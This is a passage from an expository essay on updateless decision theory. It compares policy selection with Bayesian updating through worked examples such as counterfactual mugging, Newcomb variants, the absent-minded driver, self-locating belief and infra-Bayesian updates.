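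In the *action-evidential* version, the agent predicts its next observation from its history and the action it is about to take. In the *policy-evidential* version, it also conditions on what it would do at every later step. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but it is evidence of having it, so an agent that follows EDT doesn't pet the kitten. In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it may meet a kitten later. They assume that seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4, being sick lowers it by 10 and petting the kitten raises it by 1.

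The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor, because it won't count its behaviour towards kittens as evidence until it meets one. The policy-evidential agent reasons from the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor, even though it may never face that choice. Conditioning on more of one's policy therefore isn't necessarily an improvement, at least if one thinks that an infected agent gains nothing by being the sort that avoids kittens.

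The distinction disappears for CDT. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that intervenes on all its future actions predicts the same next observation as one that intervenes only on its next action, since an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden state. This is consistent with an updateless version of CDT doing better than the ordinary one in the transparent boxes, because MacDermott and colleagues let the agent intervene on a decision rule that influences the predictor, whereas Everitt and colleagues let it intervene only on its actions, which come after the prediction.

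Neither extension of EDT is updateless, because both condition on the history so far. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse to look, because each knows that it would take both boxes after seeing the contents and that the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty for such an agent. An agent that had selected the policy "take only the opaque box, whatever I see" could look without losing anything.

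The policy-evidential agent can't adopt that policy even before it looks. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be *time consistent*, which means that after any possible history, the action it assigns must be the one the agent then calculates to be best. They use this requirement to rule out an absurd strategy, in which an agent plans to act wildly out of character if it rains in order to make rain less likely by its own calculation. If it did rain, the agent would have no reason to follow the plan. The same requirement rules out paying Omega after tails. UDT1.1 has no such requirement, and evaluates each entry in a policy by how much it contributes to the whole policy's value under the prior.

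### What the procedure leaves open

Dai's formulas determine what an agent should do once it has a prior, an *M* and a list of policies, but not how to obtain any of these. Soares and Fallenstein also take the sets of possible actions and observations as given, without explaining how an agent would identify them in a realistic model of the world.

The most serious gap is *M*, the mathematical intuition, because Dai doesn't explain how it works. McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't even specify how much information *M* has about the programs' source code. People can therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about what UDT recommends. MacDermott and colleagues say that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to think of it as intervening on the output of an algorithm. They add that UDT seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion problem, which has the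 same structure as the kitten problem. They find the comparison hard to settle because UDT has no formal definition.

One attempt to do without *M* uses proofs. In the version Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that following the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds one. In the blackmail case, the AI starts with the outcome of losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, but it finds one that refusing does, so it refuses.

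An agent that chooses by proving what it will win can benefit from comparing whole mappings. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and an experimenter tells each of them which of two buttons to press. They win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does and nothing otherwise. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. But the agent may be unable to prove what it will win by pressing button 1, because the amount also depends on how the other copy responds to an instruction that may be different. The mapping "press whichever button I am told to" determines what both copies do, so the agent can prove that choosing this mapping wins $500.

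The proof-based procedure requires a machine that can determine whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general, and it works poorly when outcomes are random. It can also give absurd results when it evaluates another agent's options. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would bring the best outcome and "Medium" the second best. Arithmetic proves that this program never outputs "Medium". Because a contradiction implies anything, arithmetic also proves that if the program did output "Medium", the best outcome would follow. The procedure may then select "Medium" as the program's best option.

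The procedure avoids this trap when it evaluates its own options. If it could prove that it would not select some policy, it would also find a proof that the policy led to the best outcome, and would therefore select it. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that the procedure would not select a given policy. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to represent what would happen if an agent chose differently, and consider the problem of how to represent this unsolved.

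Even with a satisfactory *M*, the agent would have to search through the policies. The umbrella problem has 64 patterns of behaviour over two days and 2²⁰⁴⁶ over ten, a number with more than 600 digits. A UDT1 agent compares only two outputs each morning, though estimating their value may be just as hard.

UDT1.1 has no general way to shorten this search, because a predictor could reward exactly one of those patterns and punish all the others. An agent that skipped any pattern might miss the rewarded one.

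## When updating and policy selection give the same choices

If a predictor might reward one pattern of behaviour and punish the rest, an updateless agent has to compare all the patterns. Few decisions involve such a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that in other decisions, conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy. The agent can then update and choose the best action for its actual situation, without considering what it would do after other observations. Two conditions are enough to make this safe.

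### The equivalence and its proof

Suppose an agent receives one observation *o* from a finite set and then acts. The conditions are:

1. The agent's policy makes no difference to how probable each observation is, so *P*(*o*) is the same for every policy.
2. The utility the agent can expect after *o* depends on its policy only through π(*o*), the action assigned to *o* itself.

The expected utility of a policy is then

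EU(π) = Σ *P*(*o*) × E[*u* | *o*, π(*o*)],

where the sum runs over all the observations. Each entry in the policy appears in exactly one term.

Let π\* be a policy that assigns each observation *o* an action *a* that maximises E[*u* | *o*, *a*]. No other policy has a larger value of E[*u* | *o*, π(*o*)] for any observation, and probabilities are never negative, so no other policy has a larger probability-weighted sum of these values. An updating agent arrives at such a policy one observation at a time, because it maximises E[*u* | *o*, *a*] when it sees *o*.

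Conversely, a best policy chooses a best action for every observation with positive probability. If a policy chooses a worse action for such an observation, replacing it with a better one increases one term and leaves the others unchanged, so the policy was not the best.

This makes the search far shorter. With six yes-or-no facts and two actions there are 2⁶⁴ policies, but an updating agent only has to compare two actions for the one combination of facts it observes.

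The two agents can still respond differently to an observation with probability zero, because it contributes nothing to the sum and the best policy in advance may therefore assign it any action. They may also differ when two actions tie, unless they break ties the same way. They must also share a prior and a utility function. Someone who thinks rain is more likely under a clear sky may carry an umbrella when the sky is clear without being any more or less updateless.

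When the two conditions hold, an agent can choose the same action without updating on its evidence. To update on *o*, an agent discards the possible worlds in which it doesn't see *o* and divides the probabilities of the others by *P*(*o*). The division scales every action's score by the same factor, so it can't change which is highest. Under the two conditions, the discarded worlds would have added the same amount to each action's score, so keeping them doesn't change which is highest either.

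### Normal form, extensive form and Savage's proverb

Statisticians knew of both methods long before UDT. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), first published in the 1960s, distinguishes two basic modes of analysis. In the *normal form*, the statistician compares complete decision rules by their average results under the prior. In the *extensive form*, the statistician updates on each possible sample and finds the best action for it.

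Take Wald's factory inspector again, and suppose one lot in five is bad. Half the units in a bad lot are defective, compared with a tenth in a good lot. Accepting a bad lot costs 100 and rejecting a good one costs 40. If the inspector tests one unit, the normal form has four rules to compare.

| Rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Accept every lot | 20 |
| Reject every lot | 32 |
| Reject only if the unit is defective | 13.2 |
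| Accept only if the unit is defective | 38.8 |

In the extensive form, a defective unit raises the probability of a bad lot from 0.2 to 5/9. Accepting then has an expected loss of about 55.6 and rejecting about 17.8, so the inspector rejects. A sound unit lowers the probability to about 0.12. Accepting then has an expected loss of about 12.2 and rejecting about 35.1, so the inspector accepts. These choices match the third rule in the table. Weighting their expected losses by the chances of a defective and a sound unit gives 0.18 × 17.8 + 0.82 × 12.2, or about 13.2 again.

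Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, described the two attitudes with a pair of proverbs. His own theory follows "look before you leap", which for him meant planning ahead for every uncertainty. The opposing proverb is "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage admitted that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess by the first principle. His son quotes the passage in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

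Savage therefore confined his theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that a world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you can't cross until you reach them. Binmore (2017) says in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else, though modern Bayesians do so all the time.

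In a small world that meets the two conditions, the proverbs don't conflict, because someone who makes each decision as it arises ends up following the best plan. UDT1.1 requires choosing a whole policy in advance even where the conditions fail, so Savage's worry about size fully applies to it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes as the default setting a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists, which is about as far from a small world as possible. Dai acknowledged that this would require solving the open problems of mathematical uncertainty and of stating human preferences precisely, both in their most general form.

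Philosophers also use "look before you leap" for Good's theorem, the claim that it is always rational to gather free and reliable information before deciding. The usual argument is that a policy can assign the same action to every observation, so the best policy that uses the information can't do worse than the best action that ignores it. In the umbrella problem, looking at the sky reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.75. But Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false, and that looking is rational only when it is a way of making your act depend on the answer to a question. The usual argument also doesn't account for predictors, such as the one faced by the evidential agents who refused to look inside Newcomb's opaque box.

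### Dai's urn

Dai used an urn to show that a procedure with no explicit updating can reproduce Bayesian predictions. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability *q* that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ *q* if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white, and the scores add up over ten draws without replacement. All scores are zero or negative, and a confident mistake earns a large negative score.

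The agent's predictions don't affect the draws, and the score for each draw depends only on the prediction made just before it. Both conditions therefore hold if we count each draw's score separately. A policy has to cover 671 possible histories, but the agent can choose its response to each independently.

Consider the history "red, red". It occurs in 2/9 of the possible orders. A third red ball follows in 1/12 of all orders and a white ball in 5/36. The agent's response to this history therefore contributes

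1/12 × log₂ *q* + 5/36 × log₂(1 − *q*)

to its expected total, which is highest at *q* = (1/12) ÷ (2/9) = 3/8. An updating agent gets the same answer by noticing that three of the eight remaining balls are red. In general, with *r* red balls left among *n*, the best prediction is *r*/*n*. The updateless calculation never deletes the orders that begin with a white ball. The agent never meets the history "red, red" in those orders, so its response to that history can't change its score there.

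In Dai's sample run, the first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, and the final score is about −7.98. Any other order would give the same total, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the probabilities the agent gives to the colours it sees always multiply to 1/252. An agent that predicts 0.5 before every draw scores −10.

Dai also suggested a brute-force method of generating random functions from histories to predictions, calculating the average score of each and keeping the best. He thought that a large number of tries would probably come close to the best predictions. The number would have to be enormous because 671 entries must be roughly right at once, but the method needs no conditional probabilities.

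### Choices that affect later observations

The agent's predictions in the urn problem don't change what it sees next, but choices in other problems can. On the second day of the umbrella problem, for example, the agent's history includes whether it took the umbrella on the first day. Its policy therefore affects the probability of that history, and the first condition fails.

Updating still does no harm here. The agent can use backward induction, working out its last choice after each possible history and then using those answers to evaluate the choice before. This works because the agent's response to a history affects only what follows that history. The first condition is therefore stricter than it needs to be. The chance of an observation may depend on the actions that led up to it, as long as it doesn't depend on how the agent would respond to that observation or to others that never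 came up.

Siniscalchi (2011) explains that Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency, the agreement of later preferences with the earlier plan, for an expected-utility maximiser whose attitude to risk stays the same. Hanany and Klibanoff consider dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayesian updating. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* states the converse for events with positive probability, that an expected-utility maximiser must update by Bayes's rule if it is to respect its plans. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved the connection between Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency, deriving the probabilities from the agent's own preferences.

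If the point of choosing by updated probabilities is to carry out the best plan, there is no point in doing so after Omega's coin lands tails, because updating then stops the agent from carrying out that plan. Someone who updates because they think only live possibilities should matter can consistently refuse to pay.

Across a large range of problems, an ordinary updating agent has a UDT-like policy, meaning that it makes the same choices as some updateless agent would. We could not distinguish the two kinds of agent by observing their choices in even a thousand urn or factory-inspection problems. Calling an agent's choices UDT-like is therefore very uninformative unless we name the class of problems and that class includes some that break a condition under which updating and policy selection give the same choices.

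### When a payoff depends on another branch

Counterfactual mugging meets the first condition, since the coin is fair whatever the agent's policy. It breaks the second because the response to "tails" appears in both terms of the sum. Paying adds $5,000 to the heads term and subtracts $50 from the tails term, but an updating agent that has seen tails counts only the loss. The $10 or $20 problem also breaks the second condition, because each pick affects the payment after the other result.

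A small change to the urn example would have the same effect. Suppose someone who understands the agent will add one point to its score if the first ball is white, provided that the agent would have said 0.9 after "red, red". Saying 0.9 instead of 0.375 lowers the expected score for that prediction by about 1.18. But only 2/9 of orders begin with two red balls, so the expected loss before any ball is drawn is about 0.26, while the expected bonus is 0.5. The best policy now includes a prediction that is much too high. An updating agent that has just seen two red balls knows it has missed the bonus, so it says 0.375.

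Updating and policy selection can still agree when a condition fails. If Omega's prize were only $50, the policy of paying would lose $25 on average, and both kinds of agent would refuse to pay.

### When the policy changes what the agent sees

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes breaks the first condition instead. MacDermott and colleagues trace this version to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Once the agent has seen the boxes, its winnings depend only on what it takes, but its policy affects how often it sees the large box full. The table shows this for the same 99% accurate predictor and an agent that takes the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty.

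| Response to a full box | Chance of seeing it full | Winnings if full | Winnings if empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the full box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is at least as good after each observation, but far worse overall. An updating agent is right that, among agents who see a full box, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. But agents who take both see a full box in only about 10 games out of 1,000, compared with 990 for agents who would take only the full box. Even an accuracy of about 50.03% is enough to make taking only the full box the better policy.

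Defenders of EDT often ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich if they are so rational. MacDermott and colleagues note that the question applies to followers of both theories here, since both theories recommend taking the two boxes.

The blackmail case is like this one because in both, someone adjusts what the agent will see based on how it would respond. The researcher is less likely to release the virus if the AI would refuse to pay.

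### Agents that value the same action differently

The proof also assumed that both agents calculate the same E[*u* | *o*, *a*]. In the original Newcomb's problem, with an opaque box, only one observation is possible, so the agent learns nothing from it. A follower of EDT takes one box whether it updates or not. An ordinary follower of CDT takes both boxes, while MacDermott and colleagues' updateless version of CDT takes one, because it evaluates its decision rule rather than its action.

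The proof can also fail if the agent doesn't average over its prior. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, and if the agent is told that it isn't yellow, the agent must bet on red or black. A cautious agent might judge each plan by its chance of winning under the worst possible mix. If a yellow ball wins automatically, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while red guarantees only 1/3. If a yellow ball loses, red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees nothing. But an agent that ignores forgone payoffs faces the same bet in both games once it hears "not yellow", so it chooses the same color in both and must break one of its plans.

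Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, describes this as a general conflict. Agents that respond to unknown probabilities in such ways must give up either dynamic consistency or *consequentialism*, which here means ignoring what one would have won in cases that did not occur. Expected-utility maximisers can normally have both, but Omega forces them to choose too. UDT agents give up consequentialism, paying after tails because of a prize they can no longer win.

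The plan an agent would choose can differ from the actions it would choose one at a time, even when it learns nothing between choices. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses such a case, Newcomb Insurance, from a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After taking one box or both, but before seeing what is inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right.

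| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet that the predictor was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a follower of CDT trusts the predictor and bets that it was right. But only the first and third plans include that bet, and whatever the predictor expected, the first yields $50 less than the fourth and the third yields $50 less than the second. A follower of EDT has no such conflict, because it expects about $125 from the first plan and is content with both steps when it reaches them.

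Ahmed uses the case against CDT. The post replies that an agent deciding how many boxes to take has no direct control over its later bet, and should treat that bet much like someone else's action. On this view, comparing whole plans assumes control that the agent doesn't have. UDT1.1 assumes the agent does have this control, since an agent that selects a complete mapping treats every entry as its own to set, including those for choices it has not yet reached.

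## Reaching the same policy while updating beliefs

An agent that updates refuses to pay Omega because, once it has heard "tails", it gives the $10,000 a probability of zero. This assumes the agent knows it is facing the real Omega after the real toss. But Omega might make its prediction by running a copy of the agent and telling the copy "tails". The agent would hear the same thing whether it was the original or the copy, so it could update on everything it knows and still have a reason to pay.

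A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which position one occupies in the world. Someone can know every street on a map and still lack a self-locating belief if they don't know which street they are on.

### Two rules for self-locating belief

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. The experimenter wakes her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is?

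Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she weights each position by how often, on average, an agent with her present observation occupies it. Heads and tails are equally likely, but she wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so she gives heads a probability of 1/3. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she updates the probability of each world on the fact that her observation occurs there at least once, then divides that probability equally among the positions she might occupy in that world. She wakes at least once whichever way the coin lands, so heads stays at 1/2 and each waking after tails gets 1/4. Versions of SSA differ over whom an agent should count as a possible self, and the one used here counts only positions with exactly the agent's own observation.

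Cooper and colleagues show that Newcomb's problem can have the same structure. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. After heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes just that box. This predictor is right 75% of the time. An agent looking at the boxes may be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. The chance of being the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA.

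An agent that follows CDT now has a reason to take one box, because it might be the simulation, in which case its choice causes the predictor to fill the real box. With $1,000 in the transparent box, the agent takes one box under either rule. But suppose the transparent box contains $400,000. In advance, taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $650,000. Under SIA, the agent compares a 1/3 chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 with a 2/3 chance of losing $400,000, and takes one box. Under SSA, it compares a 1/4 chance of the gain with a 3/4 chance of the loss, and takes both. In this case, an agent that follows CDT therefore needs SIA to make the choice that is best in advance.

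### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem in 1997 that involves no predictor. A driver's route has two junctions that look identical, and a driver who reaches the second does not remember passing the first. Turning off at the first junction is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because the driver makes the same observation at both junctions, a policy is a single probability *p* of continuing.

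The driver reaches the second junction with probability *p*, so the value of the policy in advance is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always turning off is worth nothing.

Suppose the driver has reached a junction and uses CDT and SIA. Every trip includes the first junction and a fraction *p* of trips include the second, so the two positions have weights 1 and *p*. The driver treats the choice at the other junction as fixed. Continuing from the first junction is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*, and continuing from the second is worth 1, so the weighted total for continuing is (4 − 3*p*) + *p* = 4 − 2*p*. Turning off is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so its weighted total is 4*p*. The totals are equal at *p* = 2/3, the same probability that was best in advance.

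A driver who expects always to continue finds turning off better, by 4 to 2, while one who expects always to turn off finds continuing better, by 4 to 0. The driver has no reason to change only at *p* = 2/3. Decision theorists call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it might produce looks best to an agent that expects to follow it. This supports the policy only weakly, because the driver is indifferent at *p* = 2/3, so the reasoning allows randomising but gives no positive reason to do it.

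The match with the advance plan depends on combining the right decision theory with the right rule for self-locating belief.

| Combination | Probability of continuing | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with SSA | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with SIA | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| EDT with SSA | 0.667 | 1.333 |

A driver who follows EDT takes the present choice as evidence of the choice at the other junction. Under SSA, this driver splits each trip's probability between the junctions it reaches, then adds the parts back together, and so maximises 4*p* − 3*p*². Under SIA, the driver gives double weight to trips that reach the second junction, even though the choice already accounts for both junctions. A driver who follows CDT needs the double weight, because that driver considers changing only one choice at a time.

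### Taylor's theorem

The driver's result holds much more generally. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, considers worlds that move from state to state until they reach an end, where the agent receives its utility. The average number of steps must be finite. In each state before the end, the agent sees an observation and acts. It has no memory, so its policy can respond only to the current observation. "Cartesian" means that there is a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. The model covers the driver, both versions of Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, but if Omega predicts by simulation, the model must include the simulation as a state in which a copy of the agent chooses.

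For a given policy, let *F*(*s*) be the average number of times the agent visits state *s*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected utility of taking action *a* there and following the policy at every other step. After observation *o*, an agent that combines CDT with SIA gives each action the score

*S*(*a*) = Σ *F*(*s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the states in which it would see *o*. The policy is a CDT+SIA policy if, after every observation, it uses only actions with the highest score.

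Taylor proves that any policy with the highest expected utility in advance meets this condition. Suppose a policy sometimes takes *a* after *o*, although *b* has a higher score. If we move a tiny probability *ε* from *a* to *b*, each visit to a state *s* with that observation adds *ε* × [*Q*(*s*, *b*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)] on average, and there are *F*(*s*) such visits. The policy's value therefore rises by about *ε* × [*S*(*b*) − *S*(*a*)], so the original policy was not the best.

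For the driver, the score for continuing minus the score for turning off is 4 − 6*p*, which is also the slope of 4*p* − 3*p*². SIA gives the right weights because it counts every time the agent uses the policy, and a change of policy takes effect each of those times.

### Other policies that CDT with SIA accepts

The theorem holds in only one direction. In the $10 or $20 problem, picking $10 after either result also passes Taylor's test, because the agent, which may be real or simulated, expects its counterpart to pick $10 either way. Picking $20 with probability 1/3 each time passes too, although it is worth only about $6.67.

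An agent can get stuck like this even with a single observation. Suppose the driver's payoffs are 1 for turning off at the first junction, 0 for turning off at the second and 2 for driving past both. Always continuing is best. But a driver who expects to turn off at every junction will conclude that this is the first one, and that continuing would mean turning off at the second, for 0 instead of 1. So the driver turns off. UDT1 avoids this mistake because it evaluates the effect of returning "continue" everywhere that input occurs.

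Taylor therefore describes UDT in these environments as CDT with SIA plus some way of ensuring that the policy is the best overall. Taylor hoped the local condition might lead to faster algorithms, since an agent can check it one observation at a time. However, an agent cannot use this check alone to distinguish the best policy from one that is merely hard to improve by small steps.

### Predictors that do not run copies

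Few real predictors simulate the people they predict. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still endorse the best advance policy if the agent has suitable self-locating beliefs. Their model contains *dependants*, parts of the world whose behaviour is a function of the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a person who thinks like the agent.

In their main example, two twins face a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one of them defects, Dorothea gets 5 if it was her and 0 if it was Theodora. Theodora has taken a drug that stops her forming memories, and chooses on two separate occasions. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she believes that Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

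1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This is the probability that would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority in five cases out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and assign a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. CDT then accepts three policies. Always defecting is worth about 2.08 in advance, cooperating 88% of the time is worth about 2.19, and cooperating 36% of the time is worth about 1.68. The 88% policy is the best available and the 36% policy is the worst, so an agent whose beliefs meet every condition of the theory could still accept the worst possible policy.

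Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact translation into simulations exists whenever the dependant's probabilities are polynomials in the agent's probabilities with no negative coefficients. A square root, for instance, doesn't qualify. But a sequence of simulation models can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, and the best policies in those models approach those of the original problem.

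They also give a rule that uses no simulations and works whenever the function is differentiable. The agent weights each dependant by how strongly its behaviour responds to small changes in the agent's policy. With these weights, CDT accepts a policy exactly when, to a first approximation, no small shift towards any action would improve it. These policies include every one that is best in advance.

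The proofs assume that the dependence is continuous and that each dependant randomises independently each time it acts. A predictor that rewards only agents whose probability of taking one box is exactly 1 would violate continuity. Cooper and colleagues show that without continuity, some problems have a best policy that CDT rejects under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent always gives some probability to being an exact copy that may exist, recognises that its action makes the copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no probability to positions that cannot occur.

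The beliefs can be hard to accept. If the twins wear differently coloured shoes, Dorothea can look down and see which twin she is. An agent that applied SIA to its own observation would then defect. To recover the best policy, Cooper and colleagues let an agent assign probability to positions whose observations differ from its own, so Dorothea must take seriously that she may be someone in different shoes. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves as it does. But they are looking for beliefs that justify a policy already known to be good, so recovering that policy is not independent evidence for the beliefs.

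### Paying because one may be the simulation

In counterfactual mugging, suppose that Omega runs a simulation only if the coin lands heads, and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. Under SIA, an agent that hears "tails" is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Paying loses $100 if the agent is real, and earns the real agent $10,000 if it is the simulation. CDT therefore values paying at $4,950, the same as the policy's expected value before the coin flip. Even if the agent assigns only a 1% chance to being the simulation, paying is worth about $1.

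The agent has to care about the real agent's money, whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would have no reason to earn a prize for the real one. Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, assumes preferences that don't depend on the agent's own position, and notes that the argument then works even for a follower of CDT who never had a chance to commit in advance. The argument also departs from the rules of the problem, since Omega is supposed never to lie but tells the simulation something false.

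Stastny raises three further difficulties. One is that simulating a superintelligence in full detail would take a lot of computation, and a coarse simulation would probably give different answers. An agent that can do a calculation too demanding for any feasible simulation also has evidence that it is real. Once it assigns a probability below about 0.99% to being simulated, it should keep the $100 under CDT. Under UDT, it should still pay if Omega's coarse simulation predicted it well enough.

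Omega could also simulate an agent with different goals. If the real agent wants paperclips, Omega might simulate one that wants staplers but otherwise reasons the same way. The simulated agent gains nothing by earning paperclips for the real one, and the real agent can infer from its own goals that it is not the simulation. Stastny thinks this is mainly a problem for followers of CDT.

The wrong combination of decision theory and self-locating belief still leaves an agent open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Stastny mentions Dutch books against EDT with SIA and against CDT with SSA. An example of each is easy to build from the Sleeping Beauty problem. In both, Beauty accepts one bet before the experiment and another each time she wakes.

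| | EDT with SIA | CDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | Heads +$26, tails −$24 | Heads −$15, tails +$17 |
| Bet at each waking | Heads −$30, tails +$10 | Heads +$12, tails −$10 |
| Total after heads | −$4 | −$3 |
| Total after tails | −$4 | −$3 |

The bet before the experiment is worth $1 to her in either case. When she wakes, a follower of EDT with SIA gives tails a probability of 2/3. She expects to win $10 twice if the coin landed tails and lose $30 if it landed heads, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $20 − 1/3 × $30, or about $3.33. A follower of CDT with SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 and considers only the present waking. She values the bet she is offered at $1 because she overlooks the second $10 loss if the coin landed tails.

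Combining CDT with SIA avoids these particular traps. However, a commenter on Taylor's post cites Korzukhin's 2020 paper *A Dutch Book for CDT Thirders* ("thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3) and says it also includes policies that CDT with SIA accepts but that are not the best in advance.

The simulation argument is also uncertain if Omega bets on a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that knows the digit is even knows that it isn't odd in any possible world. Stastny points out that nobody can simulate an agent in an impossible world, but adds that a simulator could sometimes fool an agent into believing that such a world is possible.

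### The infra-Bayesian update

An agent can also reach the advance plan without doubting where it is if it updates differently, as in *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for agents that cannot assign a probability to everything. AI Alignment Forum contributor adamShimi credits the framework to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of possible evaluations of the future and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case.

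In the finite version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe, each member of the set is a pair (*λμ*, *b*). Here *μ* is a probability distribution over histories, *λ* is a weight and *b* is an amount of value called the *offset*. If *g* gives the utility of each history, the pair's value is *λ* times the average of *g* under *μ*, plus *b*. Let *L* be 1 for histories that fit a new observation and 0 for the rest. The agent then updates each pair by

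(*λμ*, *b*) → (*λμL*, *b* + *λμ*((1 − *L*)*g*)).

The first part of each pair keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The infra-Bayesian agent adds the value of the other histories to the offset, whereas ordinary updating would discard it. The agent then rescales all the pairs together, which doesn't affect its choice. If the set contains just one pair, the rescaling removes the offset and the agent updates exactly as a Bayesian would.

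The offset matters when the set contains several pairs, as in the urn bets where a cautious agent that ignored forgone payoffs had to break one of its plans. The urn holds 30 red balls, *k* black balls and 60 − *k* yellow balls. In the first game yellow wins automatically, so the offset after the agent hears "not yellow" is (60 − *k*)/90. Betting on black adds *k*/90, which makes the total 2/3 whatever the mix. Betting on red adds 30/90, and the total could be as low as 1/3. In the second game yellow loses, so the offset is zero and red is the safer bet. The agent therefore bets on black in the first game and on red in the second, as it planned.

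To handle counterfactual mugging, Kosoy and Appel also represent a perfect predictor by including a hypothesis for each prediction it might have made. Under each hypothesis, the agent gets infinite utility if its behaviour shows that the prediction was wrong, so an agent that looks only at the worst case ignores hypotheses that its policy would contradict. After tails, the hypothesis "Omega predicted payment" has an offset of 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, and "Omega predicted refusal" has an offset of zero. Paying is worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. The agent has updated on the coin toss, but its offsets preserve the value from the heads branch, which UDT keeps by never deleting that branch.

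The device works only if the agent's behaviour can expose a false prediction. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, suppose the agent would take only the second box on seeing it full. Under the hypothesis that the predictor expected it to take both, the second box is empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing contradicts the prediction. The agent's worst case is then the $1,000 in the other box. Taking both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer taking only the second, which is the policy UDT selects. If the predictor sometimes filled the box by mistake, the agent's behaviour could expose the false prediction and the tie would disappear.

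### Learning a policy from rewards

The agents so far know what problem they face, whereas a reinforcement learner has to find a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that keep an estimate of each action's value and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards may depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. In one of the paper's examples, other drivers cut off a self-driving car more often because it has a reputation for caution, even on a day when it drives aggressively.

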